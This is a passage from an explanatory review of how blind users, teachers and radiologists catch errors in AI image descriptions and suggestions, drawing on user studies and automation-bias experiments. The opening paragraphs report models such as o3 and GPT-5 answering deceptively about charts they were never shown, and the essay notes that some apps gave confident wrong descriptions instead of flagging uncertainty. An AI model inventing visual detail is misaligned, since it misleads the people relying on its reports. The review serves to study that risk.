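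The rate also varies greatly between models from the same company. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 reports a test that removed the images from a set of questions about charts. GPT-5 responded deceptively in 9% of cases, against 87% for the earlier model o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when a task was impossible. In a later test of the same kind, which measured how often models attempted an answer, the newer model did worse, with a rate of 89% for GPT-5.2 against 34% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI describes the measure differently in its documents for the two tests, so rates from one can't safely be compared with rates from the other.

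Part of the reason was that some questions demanded only a whole number, which left no room to say that the chart was missing. When OpenAI allowed a looser format, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, while GPT-5.1's stayed at 34%. An app that asks a model for short answers may therefore remove a warning that the user would otherwise have seen.

These examples show that a model can produce specific visual detail without an image, but not how often it invents details when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. They also observed no noticeable difference between descriptions written without an image and descriptions of real images, but they did not test this on readers. Because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the answers a model gives with and without it.

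Correct answers can mislead in the same way. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They then trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions were written, which would not help with a real patient. Likewise, if a user tests an app on a few familiar pictures and gets correct, detailed answers, they may have learned little about whether it can read an unfamiliar one.

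### How wording affects what readers believe

Experiments with text-only systems suggest that readers take wording into account, though they would do better to ignore it if wording is a poor guide to accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
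| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The difference between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 25 judgements. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident".

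People relied on answers with a phrase such as "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, though the phrase expresses little certainty or doubt. These results suggest that an answer needn't sound especially confident for people to accept it. Feedback on drawings often has no such phrase, as in "Add arrows to show water rising from the sea", and the results don't show how people treat an instruction like that.

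Readers' strong response to hedges could help them if a model hedged mainly when it was wrong, because they would reject its errors and keep its correct answers. If it hedged at random, they would reject correct and incorrect answers equally, and if it hardly ever hedged, they would have little reason to reject anything. The direct feedback in the science-drawing study is closest to the last case. If a model hedged every comment, readers might discard good advice along with bad, or learn to ignore the hedges.

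*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), also a text-only study, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. If someone is 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of them are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. The researchers averaged these gaps across confidence levels. When people read the model's standard explanations, their confidence matched its accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the model's accuracy.

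The model's confidence therefore contained information that readers did not get from its explanations. People may still have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who overrates every answer by the same amount can rank them correctly, just as a reviewer can be good at distinguishing errors from correct content but flag too few. But overrating affects how much people check, because a teacher who thinks that 95% of the comments are sound has less reason to check them than one who knows that half the pieces contain an error.

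Both experiments involved answers to questions without images, so they apply most directly to people who use only the text, such as blind users and teachers who don't look back at the drawing. Readers who do look have much better evidence than the wording and may rely on the wording less.

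## What blind and low-vision users catch

A blind person can't compare an app's description with the picture, but they usually have other information to check it against. They may be holding the object or know what is in their own cupboard. Few studies, most of them small, have tested how many errors this information exposes.

### Early studies of automatic captions

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with photographs. Microsoft software had written the captions, and four of them were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and some captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident". Participants still believed many of the wrong ones.

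When a caption didn't fit its tweet, participants tended to invent a connection. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that the country's best days were behind it, above a photograph of herself walking on stage. The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the tweet would make sense if the man on the skateboard was older. She had said that she only half trusted the captions and normally asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it, but she would probably have shared this one.

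The researchers then asked 100 blind and visually impaired people to rate captions online. Respondents trusted captions that fitted the tweet slightly more than captions that clashed with it (2.0 against 1.9 on a three-point scale). But fit did not reliably indicate accuracy, since all four clashing captions were wrong and so were at least two of the four that fitted. One of the wrong captions that fitted, under a tweet asking for wildlife photographs, described two floating otters as a bear swimming.

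Some respondents heard captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"), while others heard ones that stressed the chance of being right. Stressing error lowered trust in the clashing captions from 2.0 to 1.8, but not in the ones that fitted. It therefore helped only with errors that people already had some reason to suspect. Respondents rated their trust, so the results don't show how many errors they caught.

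### A measured hit rate

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, counted the errors that people caught. They sent 15 packaged groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, four of whom had some usable sight. The groceries included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and two flavours of the same sparkling water. Participants heard a list of all 15, then picked up one item at a time, photographed it with a phone app, and heard the app name it. If the app said "Don't know", they tried another photograph. Once the app gave a name, they said whether it was right and how certain they were. Each participant went through all the items twice.

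The app only chose among the 15 products, so this was a much simpler system than a multimodal model. The paper gives averages per participant, which work out at these totals for 354 of the 360 trials:

| App's answer | Participant's judgement | Trials | Participant certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 262 | 90% |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 40% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 44 | 84% |
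| Wrong | Rejected | 38 | 76% |

Participants caught 38 of the 82 wrong answers, or 46%. The paper reports 49% because it averages each participant's hit rate. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers counted seven trials in which a participant could not tell whether the answer was right as rejections. If all seven answers were wrong, participants positively identified only 31 of the 82 errors.

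However, they rejected only about 4% of correct answers, which is their false alarm rate. On the totals in the table, d' is about 1.7 and the criterion about 0.9. They were slightly better at discriminating than the hypothetical reviewer A, and more willing to accept what they heard. Their checks reduced the share of wrong answers from 23% of all the app's answers in these trials to 14% of the answers they accepted.

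Hong and Kacorri attribute the low hit rate to products that share a shape, texture and weight. One participant easily noticed when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because the broth was more liquid. Nobody could feel the difference between Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, so a participant who was more suspicious of the app's answers about those cans would have rejected right and wrong ones alike. The d' of 1.7 is an average over all errors, from those that were easy to feel to those that were impossible to feel.

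Participants were almost as sure about the errors they accepted as about the correct answers, so their certainty was little help in deciding what to check again. They also didn't improve with practice, catching 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that chance could explain. They spent less time on each judgement in the second round.

The hit rate could be lower in ordinary use, because people would not be looking for errors or know the 15 possible answers in advance. It could also be higher, because people can get help from another app or a sighted person. The task asked them to judge the answer the app had just given, so it tested only touch, memory and any remaining sight.

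### What people say about their own checking

After the task, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Hong and Kacorri had also interviewed them about the apps they used at home, covering 20 pairings of a participant with an app. In six pairings, the participant reported never encountering an error, and in nine, never verifying the output. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," said one. Some didn't verify because they trusted the app, and others because they thought mistakes would be obvious.

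Because these answers cover only the errors that people noticed, someone who catches few may sincerely report that the app makes few.

The same problem affects a larger survey. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States how often they met different errors when an app identified a product. They reported missing information most often and completely invented captions least often. Invented captions may be rarer, but they are also harder to notice. Someone who wants to know the colour of a lipstick will notice if the app leaves it out, but may never find out if the app invents a plausible one.

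Researchers can avoid this problem by judging the answers themselves. The diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) compared a multimodal app's answers with the photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken. It put answers that mixed true and false information, such as cooking instructions with the wrong temperature, in a separate category. This method measures how often the app is wrong, but a study would also need the user's verdict on each answer to measure how many errors users catch.

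### Longer answers

A multimodal model's answer may run to a paragraph and make many claims that a listener can't check by touch. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to judge long answers to questions that blind people had asked about photos they had taken. Early versions of GPT-4V and Gemini wrote some of the answers, and people experienced in describing images wrote the rest.

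Blind and low-vision evaluators gave answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and human describers high plausibility ratings, averaging 0.84 out of 1, even though some evaluators also had a short human description of the photograph. But the answers differed in quality. In a software comparison with short reference answers, GPT-4V scored 0.76, the human describers 0.71 and Gemini 0.63. Sighted evaluators who had the photograph also rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than the others.

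Huh and colleagues conclude that blind evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. This comparison needs care because the sighted evaluators who had the photograph rated correctness instead. Only those without it rated plausibility, as the blind evaluators did. The ratings also don't measure how often either group detected false answers, since no one had to identify them.

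In interviews, blind evaluators said that details made an answer seem more correct and expressions of uncertainty made it seem less so. Answers from GPT-4V and the human describers often included a warning that the photograph was too poor to be sure. Gemini's answers seldom did, and it declined to answer only 14% of the questions that could not be answered from the photograph. Blind evaluators trusted Gemini's short answers partly because they left out these warnings.

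### Five checks on a medicine label

Both experiments gave participants fewer ways to check than they have at home. Alharbi and colleagues documented the methods people use at home in interviews with 26 people. A hypothetical example helps to compare these methods. A blind woman collects a bottle of liquid medicine labelled "Take 2.5 ml twice a day". Her photograph is slightly blurred, and her app reads the label as "Take 5 ml twice a day". A standard medicine spoon holds 5 ml, so the instruction sounds normal.

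Blind and low-vision users can first check an app's description by touch, hearing and smell. One interviewee knew from the feel of the packet that a supposed ice pop was corn on the cob, and another could tell canned vegetables apart by shaking them. A user holding a bottle of medicine would know at once if the app called it a box of tablets. This check takes seconds, but it only works on things within reach and usually depends on having handled something similar before. It can't reveal a printed number, so if the app misread the dose as 5 ml, the user would still believe it.

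A new photograph can expose an error caused by blur, glare or a label that faces the wrong way. If the app reads a dose as 2.5 ml after giving a different figure the first time, the user knows that one of the two readings is wrong, though not which. But they can't see whether the new photograph is sharper, and a second blurred one may produce the same mistake. Bottles are especially awkward. One interviewee had to keep turning a round prescription bottle so that the app could read it.

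Retaking photographs also takes time. Most people in Garg and colleagues' survey needed two or three photographs to identify a product, and nearly half needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. People may retake photographs mainly when the app indicates that it has failed, which a wrong answer doesn't do. In Hong and Kacorri's study, participants worked hard to improve a photograph after the app answered "Don't know", most often by turning the object round.

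A second app can expose a mistake that only the first makes. Switching apps or modes can also reveal something the first attempt missed. One interviewee's app found no image in document mode but read the page when they switched to a mode for short text. However, two apps may share a model. Garg and colleagues note that the three tools their respondents used most, Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT, all relied on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class. The woman might therefore hear "5 ml" from both apps and take it as confirmation. When apps disagree, the user may still not know what the object is. One interviewee's apps described the same thing as a clock and as a hat, and the interviewee didn't know whether it was either. Chen, Iyer and Pavel's prototype automates this kind of comparison.

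Older software that only recognises characters may sometimes be a better way to check a model's output than another multimodal model, because its mistakes are often easier to recognise. Interviewees were used to hearing web addresses that ended in "dot corn" and knew this meant "dot com". An app that turns characters into fluent sentences can hide mistakes. One such app read "10/01" on a form as a deadline of October 1st, when the deadline was 10 January. If it had read out only the numbers, the user could have noticed that the date was ambiguous.

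Users can check an output against what they already know with almost no effort and no equipment. One interviewee dismissed a description of a bar they knew well because it named brands that the bar didn't sell. The woman would catch the wrong dose if she had taken the medicine before, or if the pharmacist had told her the dose. With a new prescription, she knows only that 5 ml is a common amount, which makes the error more believable. Background knowledge can also lead users to doubt a true answer. An interviewee who worked in schools was sceptical when an app described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one there. A colleague confirmed that there was one.

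Sometimes users' knowledge helps them catch an error only after it has had consequences. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents called the pharmacy because a prescription was taking far too long to finish. The woman's bottle would run out in half the expected time, but by then she would have taken a double dose for days.

A sighted person can read the number directly, so this is the most reliable of the five checks for her label. It can also expose errors that touch or background knowledge would not reveal. The helper can still misread small print or leave something out, and she may have to wait for one. Asking also means giving up some privacy, and more than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they would rely mainly on AI when personal privacy mattered most. It can strain relationships too. The daughter who checked pictures for the participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study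 had begun to complain about being asked. Calling the pharmacist would be a good alternative, because the pharmacist can look up the prescription without seeing the bottle. Some people also use ScripTalk, which reads medicine details aloud from an electronic tag instead of a photograph.

The easiest checks would therefore miss this error, and the reliable one takes more effort. Many of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees saved sighted help for tasks where a mistake would be serious. That is a better rule than asking for help only when an answer sounds doubtful, because a wrong dose may sound plausible. However, 45% of respondents in Garg and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read a medicine label, and more than half rarely or never verified product captions with a sighted person.

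### Why pears can pass for peaches

Garg and colleagues' respondents described apps that had identified green beans as spark plugs and a pair of boots as food. They also described a smaller but far more dangerous mistake, in which an app identified canned pears as canned peaches in a household where the husband was very allergic to peaches.

A check can expose an error only if its result would be different when the claim is false. If a model mistakes a can of green beans for a set of spark plugs, a user can detect the error by picking up the can. But a can of pears and a can of peaches weigh about the same and sound alike when shaken, and either could be in the cupboard, so shaking the can is no better a test than asking whether a comment on a drawing sounds plausible.

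This also explains why MacLeod and colleagues' participant didn't recognize the skateboarder as an error, although he was so out of place. Almost any picture could accompany a tweet, so an odd caption didn't contradict anything she knew for certain. The owner of the Apsara T-shirt was better able to catch an error because they knew their own shirts. For users to catch an error, it has to conflict with something they firmly know, because they can explain away a conflict with a vague sense of what is likely.

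Omissions can be just as hard to catch. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees used an app that read the text on forms but didn't mention the checkboxes or the blank spaces for answers. The text made sense without them, so a user who had never filled in such a form would have no reason to ask.

### Poor photographs

Garg and colleagues also tested how well four models identified products in 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken. Researchers had confirmed what each photograph showed, so a sighted person could identify every product. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the visible details, such as brand and flavour, and contained no major error.

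| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No quality problems (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| At least one problem (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| Several problems (670 of the 1,130) | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The other two models, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, got fewer than half of the poor photographs right. The table counts a missing flavour as a failure, so its failure rates aren't rates of grounding errors. Newer models outperform all four and may handle blur better.

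Blind users may miss errors because the app is least reliable when the photograph is poor, and they may not know that it is. Blur reduced accuracy the most. The app could often still read large brand names in a blurred photograph but not small print, so a caption could name the right brand and get the variety wrong. A user who recognises the brand may assume that the app has read the whole label correctly, which is a risk with medicine bottles because the dose is usually in small print.

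Some apps point out problems with a photograph, which can help, but respondents said that Be My AI often flagged a photograph as unclear without explaining how to fix it. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough.

### Long spoken answers

Even a correct answer can be hard to use if it is long. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 blind people tried to control what Be My AI told them. The participants practised in a lab, used the app for 10 days in daily life, and then discussed it with the researchers. The team analysed 418 interactions, according to the University of Maryland's account of its study (Robinson, 2026). Questions typically had 10 to 20 words, and the app's answers had more than 10 times as many.

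The app began each conversation with a full description of the photograph, which more than half of the participants called a serious problem. One of them only wanted to find her keys. A sighted reader can skim a paragraph for the word "keys", but a blind user often has to listen until it comes up. The study didn't measure how many errors participants caught, but someone waiting for one detail will probably pay less attention to the accuracy of everything else, and a spoken sentence is harder to go back to than a printed one.

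Participants worked around the problem, for example by telling the app why they were asking. A woman checking bread dough asked separate questions about its size, surface, air bubbles and flour, which she called "the only way to make sure that it was 100% correct". Separate questions produce shorter answers that are easier to compare with the dough. But the same model answers all of them, so the answers can agree and still be wrong. Pressing the dough with a finger would be a more independent test.

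Challenging the app also doesn't reliably expose an error. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees told Be My AI that it had misread a phone extension, the app apologised. When another asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, the app still called it a hiking pole. Both interviewees already knew the right answer, and someone who didn't would have learned little from either reply.

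Shorter answers would make the needed detail easier to find, but they can omit things users don't know to ask about. Huh and colleagues asked eight blind and low-vision people to compare short answers with long ones, and they generally preferred the long ones, except for questions about a single attribute such as the colour of a T-shirt. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) had 10 blind and low-vision people ask questions about 3D models and rebuild them in clay. Researchers played the part of an AI system and answered from prepared scripts. Participants could form a general impression of an object but struggled to specify changes to it, because that depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. A short answer to "How much do I take?" could likewise leave out a warning printed just below the dose.

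## What reviewers catch when they can see the image

A teacher with the water-cycle drawing on the desk has the evidence that the blind woman with the medicine bottle lacked. To catch an error, the teacher still has to check the drawing, look at the right part of it, and trust their own reading over the model's.

Researchers could measure how often teachers manage this by planting known errors in feedback on drawings, giving teachers both the feedback and the drawings, and counting the errors they flag. The studies of students and teachers below each come close to that experiment in some way, but none planted errors in comments on a drawing. Researchers have tested radiologists with planted errors, but these were mostly wrong labels and marks on an image, not false sentences about it.

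### Students and teachers with the material in front of them

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to spot false statements about a scene they could see. Participants followed a simulated rescue robot that could search for victims or clear rubble in a grid of rooms. They read an explanation of its latest move, marked anything factually wrong or illogical, and predicted its next move. Their marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations.

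The data don't support so firm a conclusion. The estimated odds that a participant reported a hallucination were about 60% higher when the explanation contained one, but the standard error gives a 95% range from about a quarter of the odds to ten times the odds. Participants may therefore have been unable to detect hallucinations, or they may have been fairly good at it. They also marked poor reasoning, not only false statements, and they couldn't check a claim about the robot's plans by looking at the grid.

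Some participants said in interviews that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy, but they liked it at least as much as the alternative because it could have been true of a robot with a different strategy. A teacher might likewise excuse the request for arrows because it is good advice for many water-cycle drawings.

Teaching assistants who mark essays have a stronger reason to check AI output. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of FeedbackWriter in a university economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants. For each item on the marking scheme, the software judged whether the essay covered it, highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted a comment. The assistants could change any of this, and they overturned 2,747 of the software's judgements, or 11.3%.

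The assistants found that the software tended to be too strict, and they preferred this to leniency. If it wrongly reported a point as missing, they could look for the point in the essay. They had more trouble noticing when it wrongly passed a point. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

This is encouraging for false absences, because a teacher who reads a request for arrows knows what to look for. But FeedbackWriter showed each judgement as a checkbox next to an item on the marking scheme, and the assistants used these judgements to give scores. Feedback on a drawing usually has no such checkbox, and a false absence in it can look like ordinary advice. The assistants also said they judged each item themselves before looking at the software's judgement. That may have protected them from its mistakes, but it also helps explain why marking took as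 long with the software as without it.

The trial didn't measure how many wrong judgements the assistants missed. An expert independently made 2,100 judgements on 60 of the course's essays, and the same kind of automated scoring disagreed with 15.4% of them. The assistants overturned a smaller share, 11.3%, which suggests they may have missed some errors. However, the expert and the assistants did not judge the same set of essays, and they might have disagreed with each other about some of them. The expert needed more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes per essay, which is a lot of time for a teacher with many drawings to check.

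Surveys of teachers are less informative. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 19 teachers who had tried a grading platform in their classrooms. Of the 13 who replied, 57% found the AI feedback clear and useful, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. That 18% is only two or three teachers, and it doesn't measure how much of the feedback was wrong. Some of the mistakes they reported were obvious, such as marking some pupils out of 20 on a test worth 10 points. Like the surveys of blind users, this one could record only the errors that people noticed.

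Students' ratings have a similar weakness. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 197 students practised with either fixed feedback from educators or feedback from GPT-5. "Multimodal" here describes the feedback, which combined text with a lecture slide and optional audio. The two groups learned about the same amount, but students found the AI feedback clearer, more specific and more motivating.

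Students rated the AI's and the educators' feedback almost equally for correctness, at 4.02 and 4.00 out of 5. But the feedback contained no planted errors, so these ratings can't show whether students would have noticed one. The students were also still learning the subject, so it was much easier for them to judge whether a comment was specific than whether it was true.

Annotators, who check model outputs against images for research, have better conditions for it than most teachers because checking is their whole task. But their labels are usually treated as the correct answers, so errors they miss go unnoticed unless someone else checks the same images.

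### Whether expertise protects against wrong suggestions

Radiologists examine images for a living, so they should be better able than most people to resist automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) says the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

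| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggested labels were right but a large difference when they were wrong. Even the most experienced, though, rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly.

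The last column may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because they could reject one and then choose a different wrong category. The table also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. If the correct suggestions helped, the radiologists would have scored below 80% on their own, and the wrong suggestions did less damage than the table seems to show.

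The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that people who are unsure tend to take advice whatever its source, so reminding a teacher that the feedback came from a machine may do little to reduce the bias.

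*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found more resistance among experts. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

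Inexperienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spots contained no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the software, but in only 7 with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings, compared with 9 without it. Moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 ratings without the software and 14 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 either way.

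The two studies may disagree because the suggestions were different. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole mammogram, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. A mark on a blood vessel concerns one spot, which a specialist can inspect. One who knows that a harmless loop in a vessel can look like an aneurysm can then dismiss the mark. If so, an experienced teacher should be better at rejecting "the arrows point down" than at rejecting "this drawing shows a partial understanding of evaporation". But Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level of experience, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

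Training about AI is a different kind of preparation from experience with images. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For six written cases, half received a language model's ordinary suggestions and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course did not fully protect them. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

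### How a suggestion directs attention

A mark on an image can be very useful because it shows the reader where to look. In Kim and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. But readers who follow the marks also start from the software's interpretation of the image.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the way software presents its results changes how much radiologists follow its errors. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI results. In the other three, each X-ray had a label of "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers had chosen these labels, which were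 wrong for 12 X-rays.

The presentation varied in two ways. The researchers told the radiologists either that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or that it would not. In one session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "abnormal". The results for the 12 wrongly labelled X-rays were:

| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with box |
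|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the label wrongly said "normal" (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded follow-up when the label wrongly said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong "normal" and wrong "abnormal" AI results reduced radiologists' accuracy by similar amounts, although they were right much more often when the wrong result was "normal". When the result stayed on file without a box, their accuracy on X-rays with a wrong "normal" was 67%, down about 30 percentage points from 97% without AI. On those with a wrong "abnormal", it was 14%, down about 35 points from 49%.

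The boxes reduced how often radiologists missed the four cancers that the software had missed, from 33.0% to 20.7%. This is surprising because the software drew boxes only when it reported something abnormal, so these four cancers had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that the box had this effect. The session with the box always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the result for missed cancers is based on 20 judgements per session, and the improvement is a difference of two or three judgements. The smaller improvement in false alarms was not statistically significant.

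The eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews measured attention more directly. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Only wrong prompts changed where or how they looked. This supports the idea that a wrong suggestion affects the search as well as the final decision, but the study was small and the researchers had chosen examinations with an unusually high number of AI errors.

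Readers can also agree with a suggestion they doubt. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, unneeded follow-ups were slightly less common when the AI result would be deleted than when it would be kept (80.5% against 86.0%). The researchers presume that agreeing seems legally safer when the AI result is on record. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

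A study that records only the final decision can't distinguish these readers from those who believed the software. The same applies to feedback on drawings. A teacher who leaves in the request for arrows may not have noticed the arrows in the drawing, or may have noticed them and decided the comment would do no harm.

### Findings the software leaves out

A reader has to search the whole image to find something the software missed, and may search less carefully if they assume the software has already searched it.

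Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, only 21% of the readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group who read the same cases without it. In the British eye-tracking study, the same readers worked with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 39% of the cancers the AI missed when they had the prompts and 71% when they read on their own.

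Many readers in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the makers of commercial software to have designed it to miss very little, and they worried less about what it might overlook. The study did not test whether this trust was safe, because it did not examine how readers responded when the software missed an aneurysm. Some readers said that having the software encouraged complacency and that they should make a deliberate effort to review the whole scan.

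*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows that radiologists can both gain and lose by feeling reassured when the software flags nothing. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. They read them first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that scored each examination and marked suspicious areas.

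With the AI, the reviewers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. But they recalled 53 healthy women for further tests, down from 124, so following the AI was often the right choice. In ordinary screening, where almost all the women are healthy, the drop in unneeded recalls would matter even more relative to the additional missed cancers.

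The radiologists mostly gave way when their own evidence was weak. On examinations they had first rated 3 on a 1-to-5 scale of suspicion, they withdrew their concern after seeing the AI result in 30% of cases for one reading position and 48% for the other. They rarely did so on examinations rated 4 or 5, or when they had seen three or more signs of cancer. Likewise, a teacher who has seen three bold blue arrows is unlikely to believe that they are missing, but may give way if the only evidence is a faint pencil line that might be an arrow.

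These results apply better to some grounding errors than to others. The label "normal" means that nothing in the image is wrong, so it gives reviewers nothing specific to look for. The nearest equivalent in feedback is an omission, or a general comment such as "Everything important is here." A false absence identifies the thing that is supposedly missing, and FeedbackWriter's assistants found errors of that kind easier to check. The radiology results are therefore a stronger reason to worry about what feedback leaves out than to expect teachers to miss a specific false absence once they look at the drawing.

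### When errors are rare

The best available evidence on whether reviewers grow less watchful when errors are rare concerns rare cancers, not rare errors by AI.

The mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study came from a screening programme, so the researchers could compare their own radiologists' decisions with the original ones. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, but half of the women in the study had it, and the researchers did not tell the radiologists this. The last two columns below give signal detection measures of discrimination and readiness to flag, calculated from the paper's counts.

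| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Discrimination (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The radiologists in the study found more cancers but recalled far more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and unintentionally began to flag examinations on less evidence. The change in the criterion fits this explanation. Radiologists were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue in ordinary screening, so the results don't show that the rarity of cancer impairs this ability.

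The comparison has other weaknesses. The original decisions came from different radiologists, who knew about each woman's earlier biopsies and any symptoms she had reported. The study radiologists did not have this information, which probably explains some of their lower discrimination. False alarms also sent women for further tests in the original screening but had no consequences in the study.

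If the same change happens when people review a model's comments, then as the model improves they will need stronger evidence before they object, and their hit rate will fall. Fewer errors may still get through, because the model makes fewer. Suppose a model's false comments fall from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, and the teacher's hit rate falls from 80% to 60%. The number of false comments that get through then falls from four to two. The hit rate would have to fall below 20% for the better model to leave more errors in the feedback. But the pupils who still receive a false comment may be worse off if they have learned to trust the feedback completely.

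Reading times suggest that people work faster with AI, though they don't show what people skip. Kim and colleagues' readers took 136 seconds per scan with the software and 179 without it, and both experts and beginners saved time. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, two radiologists' average reading time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. Some of this saving is what the software is for, but a reader who spends less time on the image also has less chance of noticing something the software missed.

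People who get used to software doing part of the looking may miss more when it is off. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared only three months before with three months after, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

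### How far the experiments apply to ordinary practice

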